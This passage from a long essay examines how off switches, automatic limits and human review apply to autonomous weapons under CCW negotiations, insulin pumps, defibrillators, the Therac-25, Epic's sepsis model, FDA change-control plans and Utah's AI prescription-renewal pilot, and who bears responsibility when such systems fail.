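Under the draft, a weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate would be illegal even if it had a perfect off switch. The draft also recommends limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. Matthias pointed out that tests can go out of date when a machine keeps learning. The draft tries to prevent this by saying that the system should not be able to make significant changes to the limits of its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning in the field.

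Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that the December draft was less strict than an earlier one. The earlier draft had called on states to ensure that effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using the weapon. Under the December draft, those people need only be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects. A commander might anticipate that a weapon will destroy most of the vehicles in a valley without being able to explain why it also hit an ambulance. The missing words therefore matter both to the commander and to the victims' families, who want an explanation afterwards.

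In September, Singapore's delegate defended the word "anticipated" by pointing out that the legal test concerns a weapon's normal or expected future use and doesn't require perfect prediction. This is correct, but "adequately predictable" wouldn't have required perfect prediction either.

Negotiators disagreed more fundamentally about whether people must be able to intervene after launch. They discussed wording under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant control, which contradicts the idea of an autonomous weapon. Constant control would also be impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. Israel's delegate argued that people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan its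 mission and decide to activate it.

Both have a point, since a person who checks the surroundings, sets strict limits and then launches a weapon has made a real decision. But that decision rests on the information available at the time, and it can't stop the weapon if a school bus drives into the area two minutes later. Singapore's example also doesn't support giving up the power to intervene in slower weapons, since a drone that circles for three hours leaves plenty of time to call it back.

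### The September compromise

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after several late changes. The day before, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had presented a revised draft that dropped a paragraph on manufacturing. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of that session, he explains that some countries would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

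In den Bosch also changed a passage about how well people understand these weapons. The December draft called on states to ensure that the weapons' capabilities, limitations and expected effects "are understood". He thought this was difficult to ensure, so the revised passage calls on states to ensure only that these can be understood. This protects civilians less, since an officer may launch an understandable weapon without having read the manual. The fact that she could have understood it would still be enough to blame her under the knowledge condition.

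The negotiators also had to decide which weapons count as autonomous. On 4 September, In den Bosch told them that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for, according to a United Nations transcript. Under the distinction he drew, a system counts as autonomous if it chooses targets within a category such as "tanks". A system that attacks only a particular group that officers have chosen themselves, such as one formation of vehicles, seems to fall outside the definition.

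The distinction is useful for establishing who chose the target, but less useful for judging whether the attack is still acceptable when it happens. The soldiers in Sparrow's imaginary column might surrender after an officer had selected the column but before the weapon arrived. Although she had chosen the target herself, she would still need a way to call off the attack.

Governments disagreed about what they had accepted. Turkey put on record its view that the references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct control at every phase. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made important deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. According to in den Bosch, the final report still required that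 people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. It also kept the requirement of control and human judgement, along with measures to implement it.

### When the enemy jams the signal

A remote stop needs a radio link, which an enemy has good reason to jam. Jamming would prevent attacks by a version of Sparrow's aircraft that needs approval for each one, but not by a version that attacks unless it receives a command to abort. While jammed, the first version is harmless to civilians, but the enemy can also use a transmitter to keep it from attacking military targets.

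Automatic limits avoid some of this difficulty. Like the battery in a mine, a clock inside the weapon needs no signal from outside. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and could go in any direction. After a time *t*, it could be anywhere within a distance of *vt*, where *v* is its speed, so the area it might reach is

*S* = π(*vt*)²

In 30 minutes the drone could reach any point in about 7,850 square kilometres, but in six minutes it could reach only about 314. Cutting the flight time to a fifth cuts the area to a twenty-fifth, so the commander has far fewer roads and villages to check before launch. There is also less time for the situation to change.

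A direct limit on the area can be even tighter, but the weapon has to know where it is. If it relies on satellite navigation and an enemy jams the signal, it may leave the permitted area without detecting the error. A designer could make it stop whenever it is unsure of its position, but then the enemy could disable it by jamming. A time limit is a sensible backup because the clock keeps running even when the signal is jammed.

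Neither limit caps how many people the weapon may kill in the permitted time and place, so the December draft also limited the number of attacks. The chair's proposal had dropped this limit by the September session, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it. The ICRC thought it gave useful guidance and did not merely repeat the other limits. That seems right, since a group of 50 drones can do a great deal of damage within six minutes and a few square kilometres. A cap of three attacks would limit the harm even if the drones badly misidentified their targets.

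The ICRC wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A farmhouse may become a lawful target while enemy soldiers fire from it, but it stops being one if they leave and a family moves back in. A drone that set out an hour earlier with the farmhouse on its target list may not detect the change. A tank is likely to remain a military target for the whole flight, although its crew may surrender.

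Time and area limits therefore work best where civilians are few and targets don't change quickly. An army might be able to justify a ten-minute search for warships on an empty sea even if the radio link fails. In a city, ten minutes may be long enough to kill hundreds of residents. No timer would have saved the soldiers in Sparrow's column, because the aircraft attacked them at the place and time its commander intended. The limits keep a mistake from spreading, but they don't make the first attack any more discriminating. The Ottawa Convention's supporters make the same point about short-lived mines.

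Stopping can be dangerous as well. A drone that switches off its engine over a town will fall on it, and one that blows itself up scatters debris. If an air defence system reaches its time limit in the middle of an attack, the remaining missiles may get through. A weapon's designers therefore need to decide where and how it should stop as well as when. A drone might fly to an empty field before shutting down, but this requires it to navigate correctly when something may already have gone wrong.

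### Two more years of talks

The experts' text went to a CCW review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the countries gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The countries did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted such a treaty concluded by the end of the year, and 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before the conference.

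The CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia's delegate had told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies to these weapons and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide its form.

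An army that launched a weapon without any idea of what it would hit would already be breaking existing law. A new agreement would help by settling how much an army has to know and how reliably the weapon has to stop. The 1996 protocol did this for scattered mines with two percentages and two time limits, and it gave countries with older mines up to nine years to comply. The measures discussed in September had no such figures. As the ICRC's delegate noted, they didn't limit how large an area an autonomous weapon may operate in, or for how long.

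## Insulin pumps and implanted defibrillators: when switching off does harm

An insulin pump with a dead battery may put its wearer in hospital, unlike a scattered landmine, which becomes safer when its battery dies. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and many get all their insulin from a pump. A person with an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a deadly rhythm, may also die because the device is off. For both devices, the hardest of the five conditions to meet is the fourth, that being off is no worse than running.

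### How an automated pump chooses a dose

An insulin pump pushes insulin through a thin tube under the skin. An automated pump also receives readings from a glucose sensor on the wearer's body, and repeatedly forecasts the glucose level and adjusts the insulin. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID* says the pump forecasts 30 minutes ahead. The company says its larger pump, the t:slim X2, adjusts the insulin every five minutes and can give an extra dose if the wearer forgets to take insulin for a meal.

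Manufacturers' formulas are more elaborate, but a simple version of the calculation is

*dose* = (*F* − *T*) / *s* − *I*

Here *F* is the forecast glucose level, *T* is the target, *s* is how far one unit of insulin lowers the level, and *I* is the insulin from earlier doses that has not yet acted. Suppose the sensor reads 180 milligrams per decilitre and is rising by 1 a minute, so the forecast is 210. If the target is 110, one unit lowers the level by 50, and one earlier unit has not yet acted, the pump gives one more unit.

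Suppose the level is steady at 180, but a faulty sensor shows it rising by 5 a minute. The forecast becomes 330 and the dose 3.4 units. The earlier unit alone would have brought the wearer down to 130, and another 3.4 units could kill her. If her pump is limited to one automatic unit an hour, she comes down to about 80, which is still normal. But if the false readings continue into a second hour, another unit could take her to 30, which is dangerously low. The limit slows the harm and gives someone time to notice it.

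Many pumps can also stop by themselves. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G can suspend insulin when the sensor reading falls below a set threshold, or when the pump predicts that it will, according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record that PlainRecalls reproduces. The prediction matters because insulin already under the skin can't be taken back and keeps working for hours. If a pump waited until the wearer's glucose was dangerously low, her glucose would keep falling even if the pump stopped at once.

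Suspension relies on the sensor, so the pump in the example would never suspend, because its sensor shows glucose rising. The cap would still apply, since it doesn't depend on the sensor. Both safeguards limit the effect of a wrong forecast, but software can still get a dose wrong. *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* concerns a defect that could make Tandem pumps give an unexpected correction dose when paired with one type of sensor, pushing the wearer's glucose too low. Stopping the insulin early would be the right response to that fault.

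### Hours without insulin

A short stop is usually harmless. Tandem tells wearers they can disconnect its Mobi pump for a shower or a contact sport. But pumps use fast-acting insulin in small, frequent doses, so the wearer has no long-acting reserve. If roughly half of the remaining insulin stops working each hour, about 6% is left after four hours.

Glucose then builds up in the blood. The body cannot use it properly, so it breaks down fat and produces acids called ketones. The result may be diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal without treatment. It can develop overnight while the wearer sleeps.

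Whether the pump meets the fourth condition therefore depends on how long it stays off. Suspending insulin at midnight may save someone whose glucose is falling, but leaving it off until morning may put the same person in intensive care. Unlike a self-deactivating mine, which should stay inactive permanently, a pump that suspends insulin needs a way to start again. Pumps that suspend for low glucose commonly resume automatically once the level recovers, while other stops last until a person intervenes.

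### Pumps that stopped when they should have run

In February 2024, Tandem released a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the phone relaunched the app each time, and the repeated Bluetooth connections could drain the battery of the t:slim X2 insulin pump until it shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By 15 April, Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries and no reports of deaths. The recall covered 85,863 devices, or about 380 for each reported injury. Some injuries may have gone unreported, and the app may not have caused all the reported ones.

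The app could do this without giving a wrong dose. The pump was designed to warn of a low battery, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall after glitches drained insulin*, so a wearer who was awake had a chance to charge it. The FDA notice advised wearers to make sure the pump was fully or almost fully charged before they went to sleep.

In 2025, some insulin pumps shut down because of a check on their own alarms. Tandem Diabetes Care told customers that its t:slim X2 measures the current through its speaker and, if the reading is outside the expected range, stops delivering insulin and no longer works. Faulty wiring in some speakers made this more likely. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the t:slim X2 lists 59 injuries and no deaths, and MedTech Dive reports 700 adverse events in all.

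Stopping the insulin when a pump cannot sound an alarm turns a possible danger into a definite one. Engineers might understandably stop the pump because the wearer might never hear about another fault, but the pump may also be unable to make a noise when the insulin stops. The malfunction also cuts off the glucose readings on the pump. Tandem therefore advised wearers to turn on phone notifications and, if they used a Dexcom sensor, to run the sensor's own app as well. That app gives them a second source of information, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked.

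The smaller Mobi had a similar fault. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the Mobi describes software that could falsely detect a failure in the pump's vibration motor and then stop the insulin. The pump could therefore cut off a vital drug because of a false vibration fault, even though it also had audible alarms to alert the wearer. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025.

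Many more injuries followed false alarms about blocked tubing. In November 2026, the FDA announced a recall of certain Mobi pumps that could falsely detect a blockage. The pumps then stopped delivering insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of 28 October.

If a tube is blocked, suspending the pump does the wearer almost no harm, because no insulin was reaching her anyway. It may also protect her from a sudden large dose when the blockage clears. But if the alarm is false, the suspension alone causes the harm. A designer can't simply make the pump restart after ten minutes without a way to check whether the tube is blocked.

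A pump can also deliver too little insulin while appearing to work normally. In May 2026, Insulet recalled some of its Omnipod pumps because small tears in the tubing could let insulin leak out before it entered the body. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* lists 24 serious injuries and warns that the leak may not set off any alert. The wearer's glucose readings are therefore better evidence that she is getting enough insulin than the absence of an alert.

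Recalling a pump can do the same harm as switching it off. The FDA told owners of the t:slim X2 to keep using pumps that had not yet malfunctioned, with precautions, even though it had put the recall in its most serious class. Telling everyone to switch off at once would have exposed wearers without a backup to the same danger that prompted the recall.

### Stopping, falling back and handing over

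A pump that detects a fault can switch to a simpler mode instead of stopping, such as a fixed background rate of insulin that the clinician has set beforehand. This mode needs no forecast or sensor, so the pump can use it after losing contact with its sensor. The pump can also hand over to a person, who then injects insulin or replaces the pump.

Falling back to a fixed rate of insulin makes a pump more predictable, because everyone knows the rate, but less responsive. If the wearer's glucose is already dropping, a fixed rate may give her too much insulin. If a pump's only fault is a broken speaker, it might still be better to continue at a safe fixed rate and show a warning on the pump's screen and the wearer's phone. If the dosing software has gone wrong, stopping first is safer.

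Two trials give some idea of what wearers lose when the automation stops but they still have insulin. Tandem reports that pregnant women with type 1 diabetes who used its system had their glucose in the target range for about three more hours a day than women who continued their usual treatment. In the other trial, which included more than 300 people with type 2 diabetes, a measure of average glucose fell by 0.9 percentage points with the automated pump and 0.3 with usual treatment. These benefits are worthwhile, though the company reporting them sells the pumps. The comparison groups were still taking their usual treatment, so the trials show the harm of returning to that treatment, which is much smaller than the harm of having no insulin.

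Handing over only works if someone is ready to take over. When MiniMed recalled its Flex pump in August 2026 because of incomplete testing, it told owners in its *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* to stop using the pump and return to their backup plan for insulin. An adult with a syringe, a supply of insulin and some practice can do this. But the FDA lists another pump, the t:slim X2, as suitable from the age of two, and a two-year-old needs a parent who is awake and nearby. If a pump sounds an alarm and switches off while everyone in the house is asleep, nobody is ready to give the insulin.

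### The Therac-25's unexplained pauses

Even a person who is awake and at the controls needs to know why the machine has stopped. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, gave several cancer patients massive overdoses, and some of them died.

The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or produce X-rays from a far stronger beam, which had to pass through metal before it reached the patient. In one kind of accident, the operator corrected a typing error so quickly that the software left the machine set for the strong beam without the metal in place. The machine fired, then paused. The screen showed "malfunction", a number that the operator's manual did not explain, and a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation.

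Operators had seen many harmless pauses and could resume by pressing a single key, so they resumed, and the machine fired again. The Therac-25 also had a stricter halt that required a full restart, but this error triggered only the pause.

Because the machine stopped, the operator had the time and the means to keep it stopped, but she had no reason to. The first shot may already have been enough to kill the patient, in which case the fifth condition had failed before the message appeared. The pause gave her a chance to protect him from the second shot, but she couldn't use it without an explanation of why the machine had stopped. The obscure message made matters worse, because a low dose reading seemed to be a reason to continue.

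If 999 pauses in 1,000 are harmless, an operator who always resumes is right 99.9% of the time, and each false alarm will make her more confident. Asking her to be more careful will help only if the message lets her distinguish the harmful pause from the harmless ones. If it doesn't, the machine should be difficult to resume until an engineer has checked it.

The same applies to the Mobi's blockage alarms, except that the mistake there is usually to leave the pump off. A wearer who gets six false alarms in a week has to restart the pump promptly each time. She may then do the same when the tube is really blocked, and assume she is getting insulin when she isn't. She would learn from a helpful alarm that the insulin has stopped and that she should check the tube and measure her glucose before relying on the pump again.

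### Who may switch off a defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin, usually near the collarbone, and senses the heart's rhythm through a wire. When it detects a rhythm that would stop the heart from pumping blood, it delivers a shock. It has to act within seconds, often while the patient is unconscious, so there is no time for anyone to approve the shock.

An implanted defibrillator sometimes shocks people who don't need it. The device may mistake a fast but much less dangerous rhythm for a deadly one, or electrical noise from a damaged wire for a heartbeat. The shocks hurt, and patients are usually awake for the mistaken ones, so they may come to dread the next. Studies of earlier devices found that a substantial minority of patients received at least one unnecessary shock. Doctors have since made such shocks less common by setting devices to wait longer, because some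 dangerous rhythms end by themselves, but this delays treatment for patients whose rhythm doesn't.

A clinician can turn off an implanted defibrillator's shocks from outside the body with a programming device. In an emergency, a strong magnet held over the chest suspends them in most models. Neither step stops the heart, and the patient carries on as before, but if a deadly rhythm starts, the device won't interrupt it. Many defibrillators also work as pacemakers, and the clinician can leave that function on. Some patients' hearts barely beat without pacing, so turning off the pacing may kill them quickly.

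For a patient dying of cancer, a defibrillator's shocks may do more harm than switching it off. As his body fails, his heart may repeatedly fall into rhythms that set off the device, and it will shock him in his last hours to prolong a life that is ending anyway. Another patient with the same illness may want every extra day, perhaps because his daughter is flying home to see him. The machine and the medical facts are the same in both cases, so whether switching it off does more harm than leaving it on depends on what each man wants from the time he has left.

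This gives the patient a claim to control the switch that neither the manufacturer nor the doctor has. Professional guidance in the United States and Europe treats deactivation as withdrawing a treatment, which a patient who can make his own decisions may refuse at any time, even if he is likely to die sooner. If he can no longer decide, his legal representative may request deactivation, guided by what he would have wanted. A clinician who objects on grounds of conscience should arrange for a colleague to deactivate the device.

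The person entitled to stop the device therefore usually can't, because he doesn't have the programmer needed to do it. The manufacturer's technician may know how to turn it off but has no right to decide to do so. Under the guidance, the technician may help only when directed by the clinicians responsible for the patient. The second condition, that someone able and entitled acts, is met only when these people cooperate, and a patient dying at home on a Sunday night may be unable to reach any of them.

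Giving patients their own off switch would respect their choice more directly, but a confused patient could press it by accident, and one in a panic after three mistaken shocks might turn off a device that only needs new settings. Requiring a conversation first is reasonable when there is time for one. But this requirement does not justify never discussing deactivation, which clinicians can raise when they implant the device and again when the patient becomes seriously ill.

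If a patient may refuse a defibrillator before surgery, it is hard to see why he should lose the right to refuse its shocks once he has accepted it. Some people feel that turning off a working defibrillator is closer to killing than never implanting one, because the device is inside the body and the patient may have relied on it for years. But if his heart fails after a clinician turns the device off at his informed request, his disease kills him and the clinician is not to blame. A clinician who ignored the request would be responsible for any further shocks.

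### What maker, clinician and patient each answer for

Manufacturers have the best chance of foreseeing what a fault will do, and their duties grow as reports come in. Tandem might not have known in February 2024 that its app would drain pump batteries, but it knew by 18 March, when it began the recall. Its first corrected version did not fix the problem for everyone. On 9 August the company warned that some users' pumps might still be losing charge, and on 20 August, five months after the recall began, it released another correction. Ignorance might excuse the first injuries, but it is a much weaker excuse for any that came after the first reports, unless Tandem was working on the fault as fast as it reasonably could.

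The Therac-25's manufacturer did worse by removing independent hardware safeguards that earlier models had, and by at first assuring hospitals that the machine could not have overdosed anyone. An operator who trusted that assurance was causally responsible for pressing the key but had little reason to suspect what pressing it would do.

In October 2026, two women with diabetes sued Medtronic, accusing it of knowingly selling insulin pumps with a defect that could make them deliver the wrong dose, as Field (2026) reports in *Medtronic Sued Over Insulin Pump Failures*. The accusation is unproven. If it is true, the company met the knowledge condition before the pumps reached the patients and could have kept them off the market.

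Clinicians are responsible for what they control. They choose the pump's settings, check that the patient can manage without it, and arrange a backup method the patient can use. They can't inspect the software, so a doctor who prescribes a well-tested pump isn't to blame for a hidden fault in it. But the doctor would be partly to blame if the pump went to a patient who had never learned to inject insulin.

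A wearer has duties too, such as charging the battery and carrying spare supplies. If she knows that the pump has stopped and ignores it all afternoon, she is partly responsible for becoming ill. But she is responsible for acting on a warning only if it reaches her. Advising her to carry a backup is sensible, but a manufacturer could also use that advice to blame her for the pump's failure, making her a "moral crumple zone". If she sleeps through a failure because the pump's speaker is broken, she has done nothing wrong. The company is responsible for waking her because it made her the backup.

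## Diagnostic and prescribing software: withdrawal, limits on change and liability

Switching off software that only gives advice is usually much safer than switching off an insulin pump. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off an alarm for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The alarm only flagged patients to check, and staff could still look for sepsis without it.

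The alarm used the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health records company Epic Systems released in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score between 0 and 100 from a patient's records, and staff get an alert if the score passes a threshold. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the shutdown to "dataset shift", a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it processes in use. When COVID-19 patients arrived, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis changed, and the model produced spurious alerts.

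Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. But hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker. Even if the number of alerts had stayed the same, the share would have risen to about 14%. The number of alerts actually rose by 43%, but Wong and colleagues did not test how many were wrong. Michigan may have paused an alarm that had become less accurate, or one that was giving overstretched nurses more warnings than they could act on.

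### How long a failing alarm can run

Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients flagged had been steady at 9% or 10% for nine weeks and reached 15% in the third week of the pandemic. Michigan might therefore have noticed the change slightly sooner from a weekly count than from the nurses' reports.

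Nurses notice false alerts because each one interrupts their work, but a missed case triggers no alert. The sepsis model was already missing most cases before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 Michigan patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

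In 1,000 such hospitalisations, about 70 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag 180 patients, including about 23 of the 70 with sepsis, and miss the other 47. Flagging 180 patients at random would catch about 13. These results came out in June 2021, three years after Epic released the model, and by then hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it.

Even some of the 23 correct warnings may have been of little use. The original model's inputs included antibiotics, so a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

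A hospital can find missed cases by comparing the alerts with later diagnoses, but how soon it notices that an alarm has become less accurate depends on how many cases it sees. Suppose an alarm that normally catches 60% of cases drops to 33%. At a hospital with 100 cases a month, it would catch about 33 instead of 60, a drop far too large to be chance. At a hospital with ten cases a month, it would catch about three instead of six. A working alarm would catch three or fewer in about one month in 18, so the smaller hospital might need several months to be sure something was wrong.

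Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals run a model on their own patients before showing its output to staff, and that a committee keep checking it afterwards. COVID-19 caused an unusually obvious shift in the data, but a routine update to the records system can also change what an input means. The model may then go wrong even though nobody has altered it.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They measured how often each version gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The new version did so 82% to 92% of the time, and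 the original 65% to 84%. When they set the new version to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The new version is clearly better, although its accuracy may be somewhat overstated. In the test, patients counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt them to do. Sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals adopted the new version, which suggests that this effect was small.

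More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. Michigan returned to it after the 2020 pause and used it for live alerts until adopting the new version in late 2024. Running both versions silently would have been the ideal way to compare them, but Wong and colleagues write that this was not feasible because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Turning off the alarm was easy in 2020 partly because staff could manage without it, but they may find that harder the longer they work with one.

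### Approving changes in advance

A hospital usually withdraws software after something has gone wrong. The FDA also sets rules in advance for how medical software may change. A maker that significantly alters an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which is awkward for software meant to improve as it learns from new data. The maker can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application.

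The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make and assesses their risks and benefits. It sets out how the maker will develop and test each change, what data the maker will use, what results the tests must show, and how the maker will tell users. If a new version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without another application. Anything outside the plan needs a fresh review.

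Suppose a maker wants to retrain a sepsis alarm at every hospital. Its plan might require each new version to catch at least 60% of the sepsis cases in that hospital's recent records and to be correct in at least 20% of its alerts. By this standard, Epic's second version would have passed at three of the four health systems and failed at Michigan, where only 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The plan would limit what the software may do, as a maximum dose does for an insulin pump, so the FDA would not have to predict how retraining would change the model at any hospital.

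A maker could still get a worthless change through the test by luck. If it tries 20 such changes, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The maker's plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test data for each one.

The plan also applies only to changes in the software. Between March and April 2020, the sepsis model's patients changed while the model stayed the same. No approved list of updates would have detected that, so a hospital still has to monitor how well a model works, even if the model is carefully regulated.

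### Diagnosing eye disease without a doctor

IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic system that the FDA authorised, checks for retinal damage from diabetes, which can lead to blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes. Without a doctor interpreting the photographs, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

The maker tested the system on people with diabetes in primary care clinics, where it was meant to be used. Before the trial, the maker froze the software and set the accuracy it had to reach. It then compared the system's results with specialists' grades of more detailed images of the same eyes. The system met its targets for both sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears).

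Suppose a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. It sends 90 healthy people to a specialist, who will discover the mistake. It also tells ten people with damaged eyes that they can wait a year. An off switch doesn't help those ten, because nobody knows who they are. The clinic has to decide before using the system whether it can accept that many missed cases, and the answer depends partly on how many of its patients would otherwise get no eye test.

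The system stops itself only when the photographs are too poor to judge. It then gives no diagnosis, and the staff can take new photographs or refer the patient. This is a good safe state, provided that someone does one or the other.

The maker has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. This is fairer than blaming the family doctor, who has not seen the images and may not be able to read them. It also gives the maker a financial reason to find faults. But the promise covers the diagnosis, so the clinic is still responsible if it forgets to send a referral letter.

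Insurance also depends on prediction. Suppose one test in 20,000 leads to a successful claim, and the average payment is $200,000. The insurer then has to collect at least $10 a test. It needs a good estimate of the error rate, but it doesn't need to know which patient will sue. A fault in every copy of the software could produce hundreds of claims at once, and paying them wouldn't restore anyone's sight.

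### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a 12-month pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. It covers about 190 drugs, including birth control and drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Fortune (2026) reports that the list excludes injectable drugs and those for pain and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. State and federal law do not normally let software renew prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

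The pilot reduces human review in stages. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon after the software issues them, and in the third they check a random sample. According to the Healthesystems summary of the contract, the first phase covers 250 patients and the second 1,000, and doctors review every decision in both. But Fortune reports 250 renewals for each category of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

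The number of renewals doctors check matters because dangerous ones are probably rare. If doctors check 250 renewals and find none dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, since at that rate 250 safe renewals in a row would occur about 5% of the time. Another 1,000 safe renewals would lower that limit to about 0.24%. If doctors then checked only 10% of renewals, they would find rare faults slowly. At a rate of one dangerous renewal in 1,000, they would see one, on average, for every 10,000 the software issues, and by then about ten patients would have received a dangerous renewal.

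Before the pilot, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. Fierce Healthcare reports lower agreement in the first five months, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate. The software sent the other 28% of requests to a doctor, who thought it was too cautious in 31% of them.

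Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might spare patients a needless delay, but the doctors reviewed the more cautious version. A predetermined change plan would require Doctronic to say how much it may loosen the system and how it will test the result. Without a requirement like this, the software could enter the third phase based on reviews of a different version.

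After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so these results provide little evidence of how safe the software would be without a doctor.

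In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension but had no power to impose it. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its members argued that each renewal requires clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. Officials refused to suspend the pilot in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They added that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and that the board's role was advisory.

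This was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it gives no reason to think the third phase will be safe. The state later set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list. If the state cancelled the pilot, most patients could go back to asking their doctors for renewals. Some might run out of medicine first, so the state would need to give patients notice unless the fault was urgent.

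Responsibility for a harmful renewal is less clear. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company kept to its contract. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves injured patients' legal remedies and requires Doctronic to cover claims against the office that arise from the company's work. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the software. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether such a company is responsible in the same way as a doctor who signs a prescription.

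Doctronic's promise to cover claims protects the office's budget, but it doesn't relieve officials of moral responsibility. They chose to waive the law, they receive monthly reports and they can end the pilot. If those reports showed a pattern of harm and the officials did nothing, they would share the blame.

### The doctor's power to overrule

Many people would hold a doctor responsible for any decision by the software that she could have overruled but didn't. She has the training and the legal authority, and in the first phase of Utah's pilot no renewal reaches the pharmacy without her approval. She therefore meets the control condition, at least formally. Whether she should have known that a renewal was dangerous depends on what information she could see and how she was likely to respond to the software's advice.

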